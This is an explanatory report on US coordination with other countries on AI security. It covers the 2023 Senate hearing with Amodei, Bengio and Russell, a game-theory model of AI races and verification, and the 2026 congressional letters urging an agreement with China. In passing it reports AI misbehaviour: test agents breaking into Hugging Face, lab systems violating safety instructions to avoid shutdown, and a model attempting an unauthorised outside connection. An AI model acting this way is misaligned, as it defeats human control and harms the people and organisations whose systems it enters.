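# Coordination on AI security between the United States and other countries, and what stands in its way

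## What coordination on AI security means and why states find it hard

Coordination on AI security means governments working together to protect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from theft, sabotage and harmful use, and to stop them from acting outside their developers' control. It ranges from one government warning another about a cyberattack to a treaty that caps the size of new systems. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, American senators and AI researchers have asked the United States to coordinate more with other countries. Opponents say international agreements could make the country lose its lead.

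### Theft, harmful use and loss of control

Theft is a danger because anyone who copies a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that training produces, has the model. A thief who takes them from a company in California can run them on rented chips in a third country, where neither the company nor the US government can switch the copy off. Developers who publish their weights openly already lack this control. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they cannot monitor how people use the model, and others can remove its safeguards by training it further. AI security also covers sabotage, such as slipping corrupted data into a model's training so that it misbehaves later.

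Harmful use means that someone with access to a model uses it to do damage, such as breaking into computers or developing a biological weapon. The victims can live in a different country from the attacker and from where the model was built. In 2026 a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending two malformed packets of data. Defenders found it first, but an attacker with the same model could have found the flaw and used it against OpenBSD machines in any country.

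AI systems can also act outside their developers' control without anyone stealing or misusing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that an AI far more capable than people could spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do now. No existing system has done that on such a scale, though AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

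These dangers make one another worse, since a stolen model lacks its developer's safeguards. Governments do not, however, have the same interest in preventing all of them. A government gains nothing from a system that nobody controls, but it may gain from stealing a rival's model, which makes theft an awkward subject for talks between rivals.

### The forms an agreement can take

Governments can work together at several depths:

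- They can share information, such as reports of incidents, test results and new methods of attack. A government that shares gives up some secrecy and keeps its freedom to act.
- They can adopt common standards, so that a safety test in London measures the same thing as one in Washington. The United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions, and it suggests that shared ones could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.
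- They can run joint controls. The main example is export controls, national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. A single country's controls achieve little if another country sells the same goods.
- They can agree limits on development, for instance a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Such a limit asks the most of governments, because each gives up an advantage it might otherwise have won.

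An arrangement is bilateral if two governments make it and multilateral if three or more do. Either kind can take different legal forms. A treaty binds its parties under international law. Under the US Constitution, it also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block it if all 100 vote. An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president concludes without that vote. It is quicker to conclude but does not need the broad support that a treaty does, and a later president may find it easier to drop.

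A political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. One example is the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the group that the US State Department has led since December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the declaration as nonbinding.

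Legal force alone does not make a government comply with an agreement. The parties also need verification, which is a way to check that the others are complying, and consequences for any party that breaks the agreement. Both treaties and political commitments can include inspections, but neither has to.

### Where frontier AI is built

Very few countries build frontier models. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else.

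The panel took the compute shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who estimated that their dataset, gathered from public records up to early 2025, captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They still believe that the split between countries is broadly representative. They also point out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers elsewhere can rent its capacity through cloud services. China's share of notable models, about a third, is twice its share of compute. Compute alone may therefore understate China's position, although a count of models doesn't measure how capable each one is.

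Different forms of coordination require different countries to take part. A limit on frontier development would have to include both the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power in these figures. If either stayed out, the other would be restricting its own development while its main competitor continued.

Joint controls on chips need a different group of countries. The United Nations panel lists steps in the supply chain where one firm has at least 80% of the world market: the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments therefore matter to any such control, even if their companies build little frontier AI.

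Any group of countries can share information and standards, and many countries have reason to want both. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. They depend on others to tell them what these models can do.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI development or race ahead, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below represent how much each government values each outcome.

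| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and also races, so each gets 1, although both would have gotten 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when neither government is hostile or badly informed.

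The result depends on how states rank the outcomes, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers an argument for that ranking. It assumes that governments care about relative strength, and scores each state by its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a factor for how intense the rivalry is. If that factor is 1, two states that each have a capability of 10 both score 0. If one of them slows down for safety work and reaches only 8, it scores −2, however useful the safety work was. The fear of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from an uncontrolled system is further off, so both states cut safety work to the minimum.

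*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that choose at a public review date whether to pause or advance, and it assumes the same order of payoffs. It adds that a country will give up no more for verification than it gains from cooperation. In the example that gain is 2 (3 minus 1), so verification would not be worth having if either state lost more than 2 from it, in money or in exposed secrets.

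Now suppose the two states agree to restrain and to check on each other. If one cheats, the other catches it with probability p, and the cheat then incurs a penalty F. Cheating on a partner that restrains brings 4 − pF on average, while keeping the agreement brings 3, so cheating is worse when pF exceeds 1. With a penalty of 5, inspectors must catch more than one cheat in five. With a penalty of 2, they must catch more than half. If the penalty is 1 or less, even perfect inspection does not make cheating worse than keeping the agreement.

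The penalty makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If B races openly, the agreement collapses, nobody collects penalties, and A again does better by racing, which yields 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the penalty is 5 and p is 0.4, so that racing while the other side restrains yields 2. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, it expects 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better only if q is above one half. This situation is called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

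It is also unclear who would impose F. No court can force a penalty on the United States or China, so it would have to come from the other party or its friends, who could impose sanctions, withhold chips or end their own restraint. All of these take time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, nobody can punish a state for breaking out once it has pulled far enough ahead. The relevant probability is therefore the probability of catching a cheat early enough to respond, and verification methods have to provide that early detection.

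Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty, because a state that cheats loses its partner's future cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, reviews the theory and finds its conditions demanding: the players must be patient, the game must go on indefinitely, and each must see exactly what the other does. The last condition is hard to meet with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and existing measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise.

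### What the example leaves out

Coordination is harder because more than two states are involved. As their number grows, each state's restraint does less to reduce the shared danger, while the temptation to race stays the same. Dasdan traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling. The problem is eased for now because computing power is so concentrated that an agreement between two governments would cover most of the world's capacity. But a pause by those two could also increase the reward for a third country that used it to catch up.

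Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel, and they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip ownership, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though its data do not capture every owner. A government that promises other countries restraint must therefore be able to bind its own companies, which are also competing with one another.

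Governments also disagree about the size of the danger, and this changes the numbers in the table. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI, which would be a loss for the winner too. A government that shares their view might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to hold back if the other side did, even without a penalty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports similar reasoning from Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. A government that considers the danger remote and the prize decisive might value racing alone at 10, and p times F would then have to exceed 7.

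The evidence does not settle which numbers are right. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also discuss, doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond our conception. Other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly, which would reduce the value of winning. President Donald Trump, who has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", evidently thinks that value is high.

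Only some kinds of coordination are a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for how AI models handle strategic conflicts, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game, in which each side mainly wants to do what the other does. A country that has joined a common testing standard has little to gain by leaving it, so the standard needs little policing. A ceiling on training compute needs more, because each party could gain by secretly exceeding it.

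## The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, three AI experts told a US Senate subcommittee what dangers they expected from advanced AI and what Congress should do about them. Two of them wanted international agreements as well as American laws. The third asked the United States to secure its technology and keep its lead over its adversaries.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, presided over the hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. According to the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal wanted the discussion to produce "real laws, enforceable laws". Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House the previous Friday, and he called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable. He favoured licences for high-risk AI development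 and a new federal agency that would also invest in research on countermeasures.

### The dangers and their dates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was most worried about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply the steps in making them that are not on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. At the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, and saw some chance that it would happen in 2024. He thought systems that act on their own and escape control would come later, but perhaps not much later.

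Amodei reached these dates by extrapolation. He treated the power of an AI system as roughly the product of the number of chips that train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year, so power was growing about 6- to 20-fold a year. This growth rate explains why he expected rapid change, but it cannot be used to predict when a model will master a particular step in making a weapon. He described Anthropic's biology findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the details, so readers of his testimony cannot check them.

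Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He too was concerned about misuse, but he also worried about loss of control. An AI system may work out that it cannot achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and then resist people who try. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) thought this could happen in as little as a few years. He expected AI to match people at most mental tasks within a few years to a couple of decades, down from his earlier estimate of a few decades to a century.

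Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, worried mainly that people do not know how to keep control of machines more capable than themselves, or even what goals a chatbot picks up when it learns to imitate human writing. He gave no date of his own for AI that matches people in every respect. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce it, and thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. He still wanted governments to prepare, and recalled that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

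Blumenthal told the witnesses they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that nobody can predict research, so it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei's forecast about biology was the only one that covered a narrow range of time.

Some of what the witnesses described has since happened. Russell wanted regulators to withdraw any system that broke into other computers, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei suspected that models could also make cyberattacks easier, and the model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD had the skills needed for such an attack.

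There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to carry out a large-scale biological attack. This does not refute Amodei, because he was predicting what models would be able to do, and an attack also requires someone willing to carry it out. In May 2025, less than two years after the hearing, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The global loss of control that Bengio and Russell feared has not occurred.

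### Proposals for allies and for everyone

The witnesses had different groups of countries in mind for different tasks:

| Proposal | Witness | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that develop defences against AI systems nobody controls | Bengio | Allies, perhaps starting with the Five Eyes or the G7 |
| A treaty and a United Nations agency for common safety rules | Bengio | Every country, with China as the first to approach |
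| An international coordinating body | Russell | All the major countries |
| An international organisation for AI safety research | Russell | Open, since he thought all states would benefit |
| Tighter security for chipmaking machines, chips and trained models | Amodei | The United States, alongside governments that had already taken such steps |

Bengio did not expect any regulation to be perfect, so he wanted the laboratories to work out how to protect people from an AI system that had escaped control or that a hostile group was using. He preferred several laboratories in several countries to one large centre because nobody yet knew which approach would work, and different laboratories could try different ones. The network would also survive if one member failed politically. A democracy might cease to be one, and he did not want such a country to be the only one with power over a superhuman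 AI.

He also wanted the laboratories to be non-profit and ideally independent of government, so that neither commercial nor national interests would compromise their work. Some of their research would be secret, shared only with trusted partners. When Blumenthal asked about the arrangement, Bengio suggested starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or with the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. He said either would include most of the relevant expertise. In later comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio described the members as "a coalition of democratic countries".

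Bengio treated safety rules separately and wanted every country to adopt them. He proposed a worldwide treaty and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would set standards for who may have access to powerful AI systems, how to secure them and what limits to place on them. National regulators would enforce the minimum standards, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that did not comply. Bengio told Blumenthal that the United States needed to agree on safety measures with China "as the first interlocutor", and to work with allies on countermeasures. In later comments to the advisory committee, he added that poorer countries should get a share in the benefits of AI as a reason to sign.

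Russell agreed that an international body was essential. He said some supporters wanted to model it on the IAEA, and others on the agencies that set rules for civil aviation and shipping. He complained that the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and other bodies were already running separate processes with little coordination, and that none had a clear mandate to reach an agreement that included all the major countries. He wanted governments to settle the outline of such an agreement before an international meeting that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had proposed for that December.

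Russell also thought well of a research organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Unlike Bengio's network, it would not be limited to allies, because he thought every state gains from progress on safety. It could fund and coordinate research without a central site.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had proposed a similar idea to the same subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said the United States should lead but effective rules would have to be global, and he cited the IAEA as a precedent. The other witnesses were the scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM, according to the May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The law firm Pillsbury reported calls for an international agency modeled on the IAEA, and said that Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal agency for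 AI.

Amodei's first recommendation in July was that the United States secure its supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He counted the theft or uncontrolled release of a model as a kind of export, and wanted strict cybersecurity standards for Anthropic and its competitors. These measures were meant to give the country "breathing room". If adversaries could not catch up quickly, the government could require safety tests of its own companies without losing the lead. Amodei accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, but he did not want the country to abandon it and hand the technology to "adversaries who do not share our values". He did not propose an international body at the hearing.

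### What the senators asked about China and allies

Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, and whether any "rogue nations" needed to join an international body. Russell named the United Kingdom as the closest competitor, mainly because of the company DeepMind. He had visited China a month earlier and thought that Americans had slightly overstated the threat. He said Chinese developers had mostly copied American systems, and the copies did not work nearly as well. Of 50 leading start-ups at an event he attended in Tianjin, he said, about 40 had state security as their main customer. He added that China did intend to lead the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States, though less private money.

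China's share of notable AI models in 2025 shows that this assessment is out of date. The change also affects the proposals. In 2023 a senator could have read Russell's answer as a reason to leave China out of an agreement, since one among allies would have covered nearly all the most capable systems.

Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China, and what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei said he didn't know enough about Chinese components and was more concerned about American technology ending up in the wrong places. He agreed there was a danger in Taiwan, since a very large fraction of AI chips depend on the island. He estimated that new factories in the United States might take five to seven years, while he expected the biological danger in two to three. Russell said that an invasion the next day would leave the United States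 "in a huge amount of trouble".

Hawley concluded that the United States had to separate its supply chain from China's as fast as it could. He did not discuss an agreement with China on safety. A government can restrict sales to a rival and still negotiate with it, but the restrictions may make negotiation harder if the rival sees them as an attempt to keep it behind.

Other senators compared the United States with friendly countries. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said it lagged behind the European Union, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Australia and Canada on online privacy. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, wanted "an American way of putting things in place" so that the country would not simply defer to others. Klobuchar's comment suggests that even supporters of regulation might resist rules written abroad, though neither senator's comment was about AI security.

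### The argument from cross-border danger

Bengio gave the clearest version of the case for common rules. It has three steps:

1. The most serious dangers from AI cross borders.
2. One country's rules leave people free to create those dangers in another country.
3. Governments therefore have to act together.

The best-supported claim is that the dangers cross borders. As Bengio pointed out, computer and biological viruses both spread between countries, and a stolen model can run anywhere. But the claim does not hold for everything the hearing covered. The senators spent much of their time on election deepfakes, phone scams and the use of artists' work to train models. Congress could deal with much of this through American law, for instance by requiring labels on AI-generated videos.

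Whether national rules leave a serious gap depends on who can build a dangerous system. Bengio told the subcommittee that very few companies, including the seven that had just made promises to the White House, could train the largest models, and that government could therefore act. American law alone could have covered much of the frontier in 2023. The gap left by national rules has widened as Chinese developers have caught up.

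Published and stolen models also make coordination between countries harder. Training a large model cost around a hundred million dollars, by Bengio's estimate, but adapting one whose weights are public costs very little. Amodei warned that a company cannot take back control of a model after an uncontrolled release. A treaty that applied only after such a release would face the same problem. Russell considered it "essentially impossible" to police the spread of software.

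Russell proposed enforcing safety through hardware. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so governments could require computers to check each program and refuse to run any without proof that it is safe. He admitted that this would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. If it worked, the few countries that control chip production could achieve much of what a worldwide treaty would without waiting for one, though they would still have to cooperate with one another.

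Even if national rules leave a gap, governments may not be able to agree to close it. Russell argued that agreement should be possible because every state has a clear interest in keeping AI safe and under human control. He cited nuclear safety and the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But as the two-state example in the previous section showed, states that share an interest in restraint can still race unless they have a way to catch cheats. Neither Bengio nor Russell explained how an international agency would detect a government secretly training a model.

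It was also unclear what a treaty should forbid. Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a safety test that would rule out only the systems that threaten human survival. He suggested starting with behaviour that is easier to recognise, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. An international agreement could do the same, but some of these signs of danger might appear only after a system had done harm.

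Bengio wrote that if human-level AI arrived within about five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely be too slow to deal with the threats. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal told the witnesses, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Bengio estimated that the right regulation could make an uncontrollable AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not show the calculation. He added that rules would never reduce the risk to zero, because some people would ignore them.

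That was his reason for the allied laboratories, but they would also create risks. Researchers who build defences against a superhuman AI may need very capable systems, and Bengio warned them to be careful not to "create the problem that we're trying to solve". Countries outside the group might also take their rivals' secret work on powerful AI for an attempt to win the race, which would make it harder to agree on the worldwide rules he wanted.

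Amodei's approach avoids these negotiations, since the United States can protect its own models without asking China. One weakness, which Amodei himself identified, is that bad actors could build their own AI from scratch, steal a model or adapt a published one. Better security makes theft harder and export controls slow anyone building their own, but an American lead does not stop a slower rival from eventually building something dangerous. His policy gives the United States time to negotiate or to move further ahead.

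None of the three witnesses opposed regulation or international rules, and all had signed a public statement two months earlier that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The senators therefore did not hear from anyone who thought the danger was exaggerated, and the doubts in the record come from the senators' questions and the witnesses' own reservations.

### What came of the proposals in Congress

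Blumenthal closed the hearing by saying there was bipartisan unanimity that the federal government had to provide guidance. He and Hawley had already introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have made clear that AI companies cannot use the law that shields social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress did not create the licensing system or the agency either.

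Congress could not have carried out the international proposals alone, because the president negotiates with other governments, but the new agency would have helped. Bengio wanted the United States to have "a single voice" in dealings with other countries, and Russell expected that the country would struggle to take part in global efforts if several agencies and committees shared the responsibility.

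The Senate continued to seek advice on AI after the July hearing. Bengio returned on 6 December 2023 for a forum on what its organisers called "doomsday scenarios" and submitted his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee held another hearing on AI oversight. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists former employees of OpenAI and Google among the witnesses. In autumn 2026 senators again asked for the United States to work with other governments on the dangers of AI.

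## The senators' letters of autumn 2026 and their opponents

On 23 September 2026, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to President Trump, asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on frontier AI. Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington the next day. enikos.gr (2026), a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, lists the other signatories, who include Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, and Peter Welch, who supported a federal AI agency that year. No Republicans signed, including Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at that hearing.

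### What the Van Hollen letter asks for

The senators wanted common rules for developing, testing and using frontier models. They expected that whatever the United States and China agreed "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. According to IANS's summary of the letter, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), the United States had a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied these rules. A common rule would probably require the United States to make its tests compulsory and China to show outsiders how it runs its own.

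Shared tests would need little policing, but rules on development are more intrusive to enforce. An outsider who checks how a company trains a model might learn methods that the company and its government want to keep secret.

The letter also calls for people to keep meaningful control over military AI. Both countries are building AI into their forces, including autonomous and unmanned systems. A promise of this kind is hard to check because an inspector can count drones but cannot tell by looking at one whether it needs a person's approval to fire. Its owner could also change that with a software update.

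Senators wanted "technological verification" of anything the two governments agreed. They pointed out that nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had included ways to check compliance, and they asked for a similar commitment to technical work on AI. The comparison shows that hostile governments can accept verification, but not that verification would work for AI. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more specific, telling CBS's *Face the Nation* on 20 September that checks in data centres could reveal whether computers were training a model or only running one.

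The most disputed part of the letter concerns a pause. The senators called for an agreement to slow development of the most advanced systems on both sides, and asked Trump to consider a pause. Neither measure would have stopped people from using the AI they already had. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who did not sign, wanted more. According to the Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*, he called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, by which he meant an AI smarter than any human that could operate beyond human control.

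Who gains from a pause would depend on its terms. Chinese companies could keep going until they caught up if the pause stopped only models more capable than the best American ones. Stopping all large training runs at once would preserve the American lead, so China would have less reason to accept.

The senators asked Congress and the companies to continue with domestic safeguards while the American and Chinese governments talked. They also wrote that the United States would need to cooperate with many countries but had to start with China, as Bengio had advised on safety rules in 2023.

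### Other requests from Congress

Five months earlier, on 29 April, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with American and Chinese researchers, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* described him as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the danger from AI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the audience that companies could develop superintelligence within five years. Xue said the international community had been "not very effective" in dealing with these threats.

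On 30 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington raised it at a hearing of the telecommunications subcommittee. She asked a witness, Asad Ramzanali, which areas an international regime should cover (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A*, 2026). He called the international part the hardest because countries' interests diverge, and suggested starting with the interests they share. He cited as a precedent the International Telecommunication Union, which began as a telegraph union because the technology crossed borders. Cantwell agreed, but also wanted to study how non-proliferation regimes had worked.

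Those precedents suit different problems. Countries joined the telegraph union because they wanted their networks to connect, and they might adopt a common safety test for similar reasons. A pause is more like non-proliferation, which needs inspectors because governments must give up weapons they might want.

From September, members of both houses sent a series of letters to the administration:

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Main request |
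|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September | 29 House Democrats | Marco Rubio, secretary of state, and Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Sustained talks with China on AI dangers |
| 23 September | 17 Democratic senators | Trump | A formal agreement with China, perhaps including a mutual pause |
| 24 September | AI working group of the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan House group | Trump | International standards, and coordination with China on testing and incident reports |
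| 13 October | Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | A national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI |
| 18 November | Cantwell and Rounds | Clayton | Faster cyber defence and security standards for AI agents |

Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the letter of 18 September. It had four aims, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026):

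- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing channel for emergencies and for reports of unusual events
- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers.

The signatories did not ask for a pause. The two governments could set up the channel and the research contacts without slowing down any company, which made the letter easier to accept than Van Hollen's. One signatory, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, wanted a wider agreement. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported that House Democrats were circulating a letter in which she urged Trump to lead work on a global framework.

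The letter of 24 September shows that some House Republicans also support coordination with China, at least on tests and incident reports. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, sent it with his Democratic co-chair, Tom Suozzi. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) also demanded clear consequences for anyone who uses AI for cyber activity against critical American infrastructure.

In their October letter (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*), Cantwell and Rounds instead asked the government to produce safety standards faster. They also asked for enough money and expertise for CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models (called CAISSI in the letter), and for national laboratories that can test models independently. In November they warned that American defences were not keeping pace with AI-enabled attacks. One of their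 examples was a Chinese model, Qwen, that had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation while the Canadian company Cohere was testing it.

The senators' main requests in both letters concern American agencies and companies, not cooperation with allies. Allies might still benefit, since a testing body with more staff and money would have more to share. The domestic focus probably reflects what a Democrat and a Republican could agree on, since Cantwell had signed the Van Hollen letter and Rounds had not.

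### The case against an agreement

On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected a global body to govern AI and said he would not stifle a technology in which the United States was far ahead of China. David Sacks, an ally of the president, told companies that if their unreleased models scared them into slowing down, he supported that decision. But leaving the decision to each company does not solve the problem of competition between them.

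Other opponents accept that there may be a danger but doubt that an agreement would reduce it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argues that China would not stop. If he is right, an agreement would restrain only the side that keeps its word. American companies face journalists, courts and employees who talk to Congress, while China could hide a project in a state-owned data centre. Margaret Brennan, who interviewed Khanna for CBS, raised two facts that support this view. American security agencies have warned that Chinese companies are copying American AI on an industrial scale, and Bloomberg has reported that China is preparing to spend about $300 billion over five years on data centres that state-owned firms will operate. Khanna had written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms, urging them to match American companies' offer to slow down, and none had replied.

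He answered that the United States would not have to trust China, because monitors would check. This works only if the monitors would catch a secret training run in time to respond, and nobody has shown that they would. However, the companies' silence is weak evidence for the other side. Khanna had no power to offer them American restraint in return, so their silence does not show what Xi would accept in a deal.

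A trial could provide better evidence. The two governments could open a few data centres to monitors, start training runs there without telling them, and record how many runs the monitors detected and how quickly. If China refused the trial or the monitors missed most runs, Cruz's argument would be much stronger. Good results would weaken it, although they would reveal little about undeclared data centres.

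Before the April panel, Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A government that writes a standard can fit it to its own companies and values, but negotiating one with China would give Beijing a veto. In January, Kratsios told a House hearing that the administration was pushing back against global AI governance at the United Nations and the G7 to protect American companies from "stifling" foreign rules, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

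The Van Hollen letter also calls for the United States to lead, but through negotiation. A purely American standard would not bind the Chinese developers who produced about a third of notable models in 2025. Bessent is open to some coordination too. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. He seems to object to shared rules much more than to shared information.

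Whether he is right about rules depends largely on what other countries do. The United States can set the standard without Beijing's agreement if foreign governments adopt American tests and Chinese companies submit to them to sell abroad, but not if many customers choose Chinese models that haven't been through those tests.

Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, was not among the 17. On the day they sent their letter, he held a news conference to demand that Trump keep advanced AI hardware and software out of China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes him saying that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Chip controls are attractive because they don't depend on China's consent or honesty.

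A senator can support both chip controls and an agreement. Van Hollen and at least four other signatories had joined Schumer in a November 2025 letter asking Trump to restore export controls he had suspended in trade talks, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*. In May 2026, after Trump met Xi in Beijing, Van Hollen and nine other Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee said talks about keeping advanced models from non-state actors could be useful, provided they did not lead to weaker technology safeguards, according to Traders Union's summary in *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*.

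The two aims could still conflict in negotiations. China objects to the controls and might demand an end to them as a condition of a safety agreement, and a president eager for a deal might lift them in exchange for promises. But a shortage of chips might also give China a reason to negotiate. Records of the talks would help settle this if they showed whether Chinese officials make chip sales a condition and whether they offer anything others can check.

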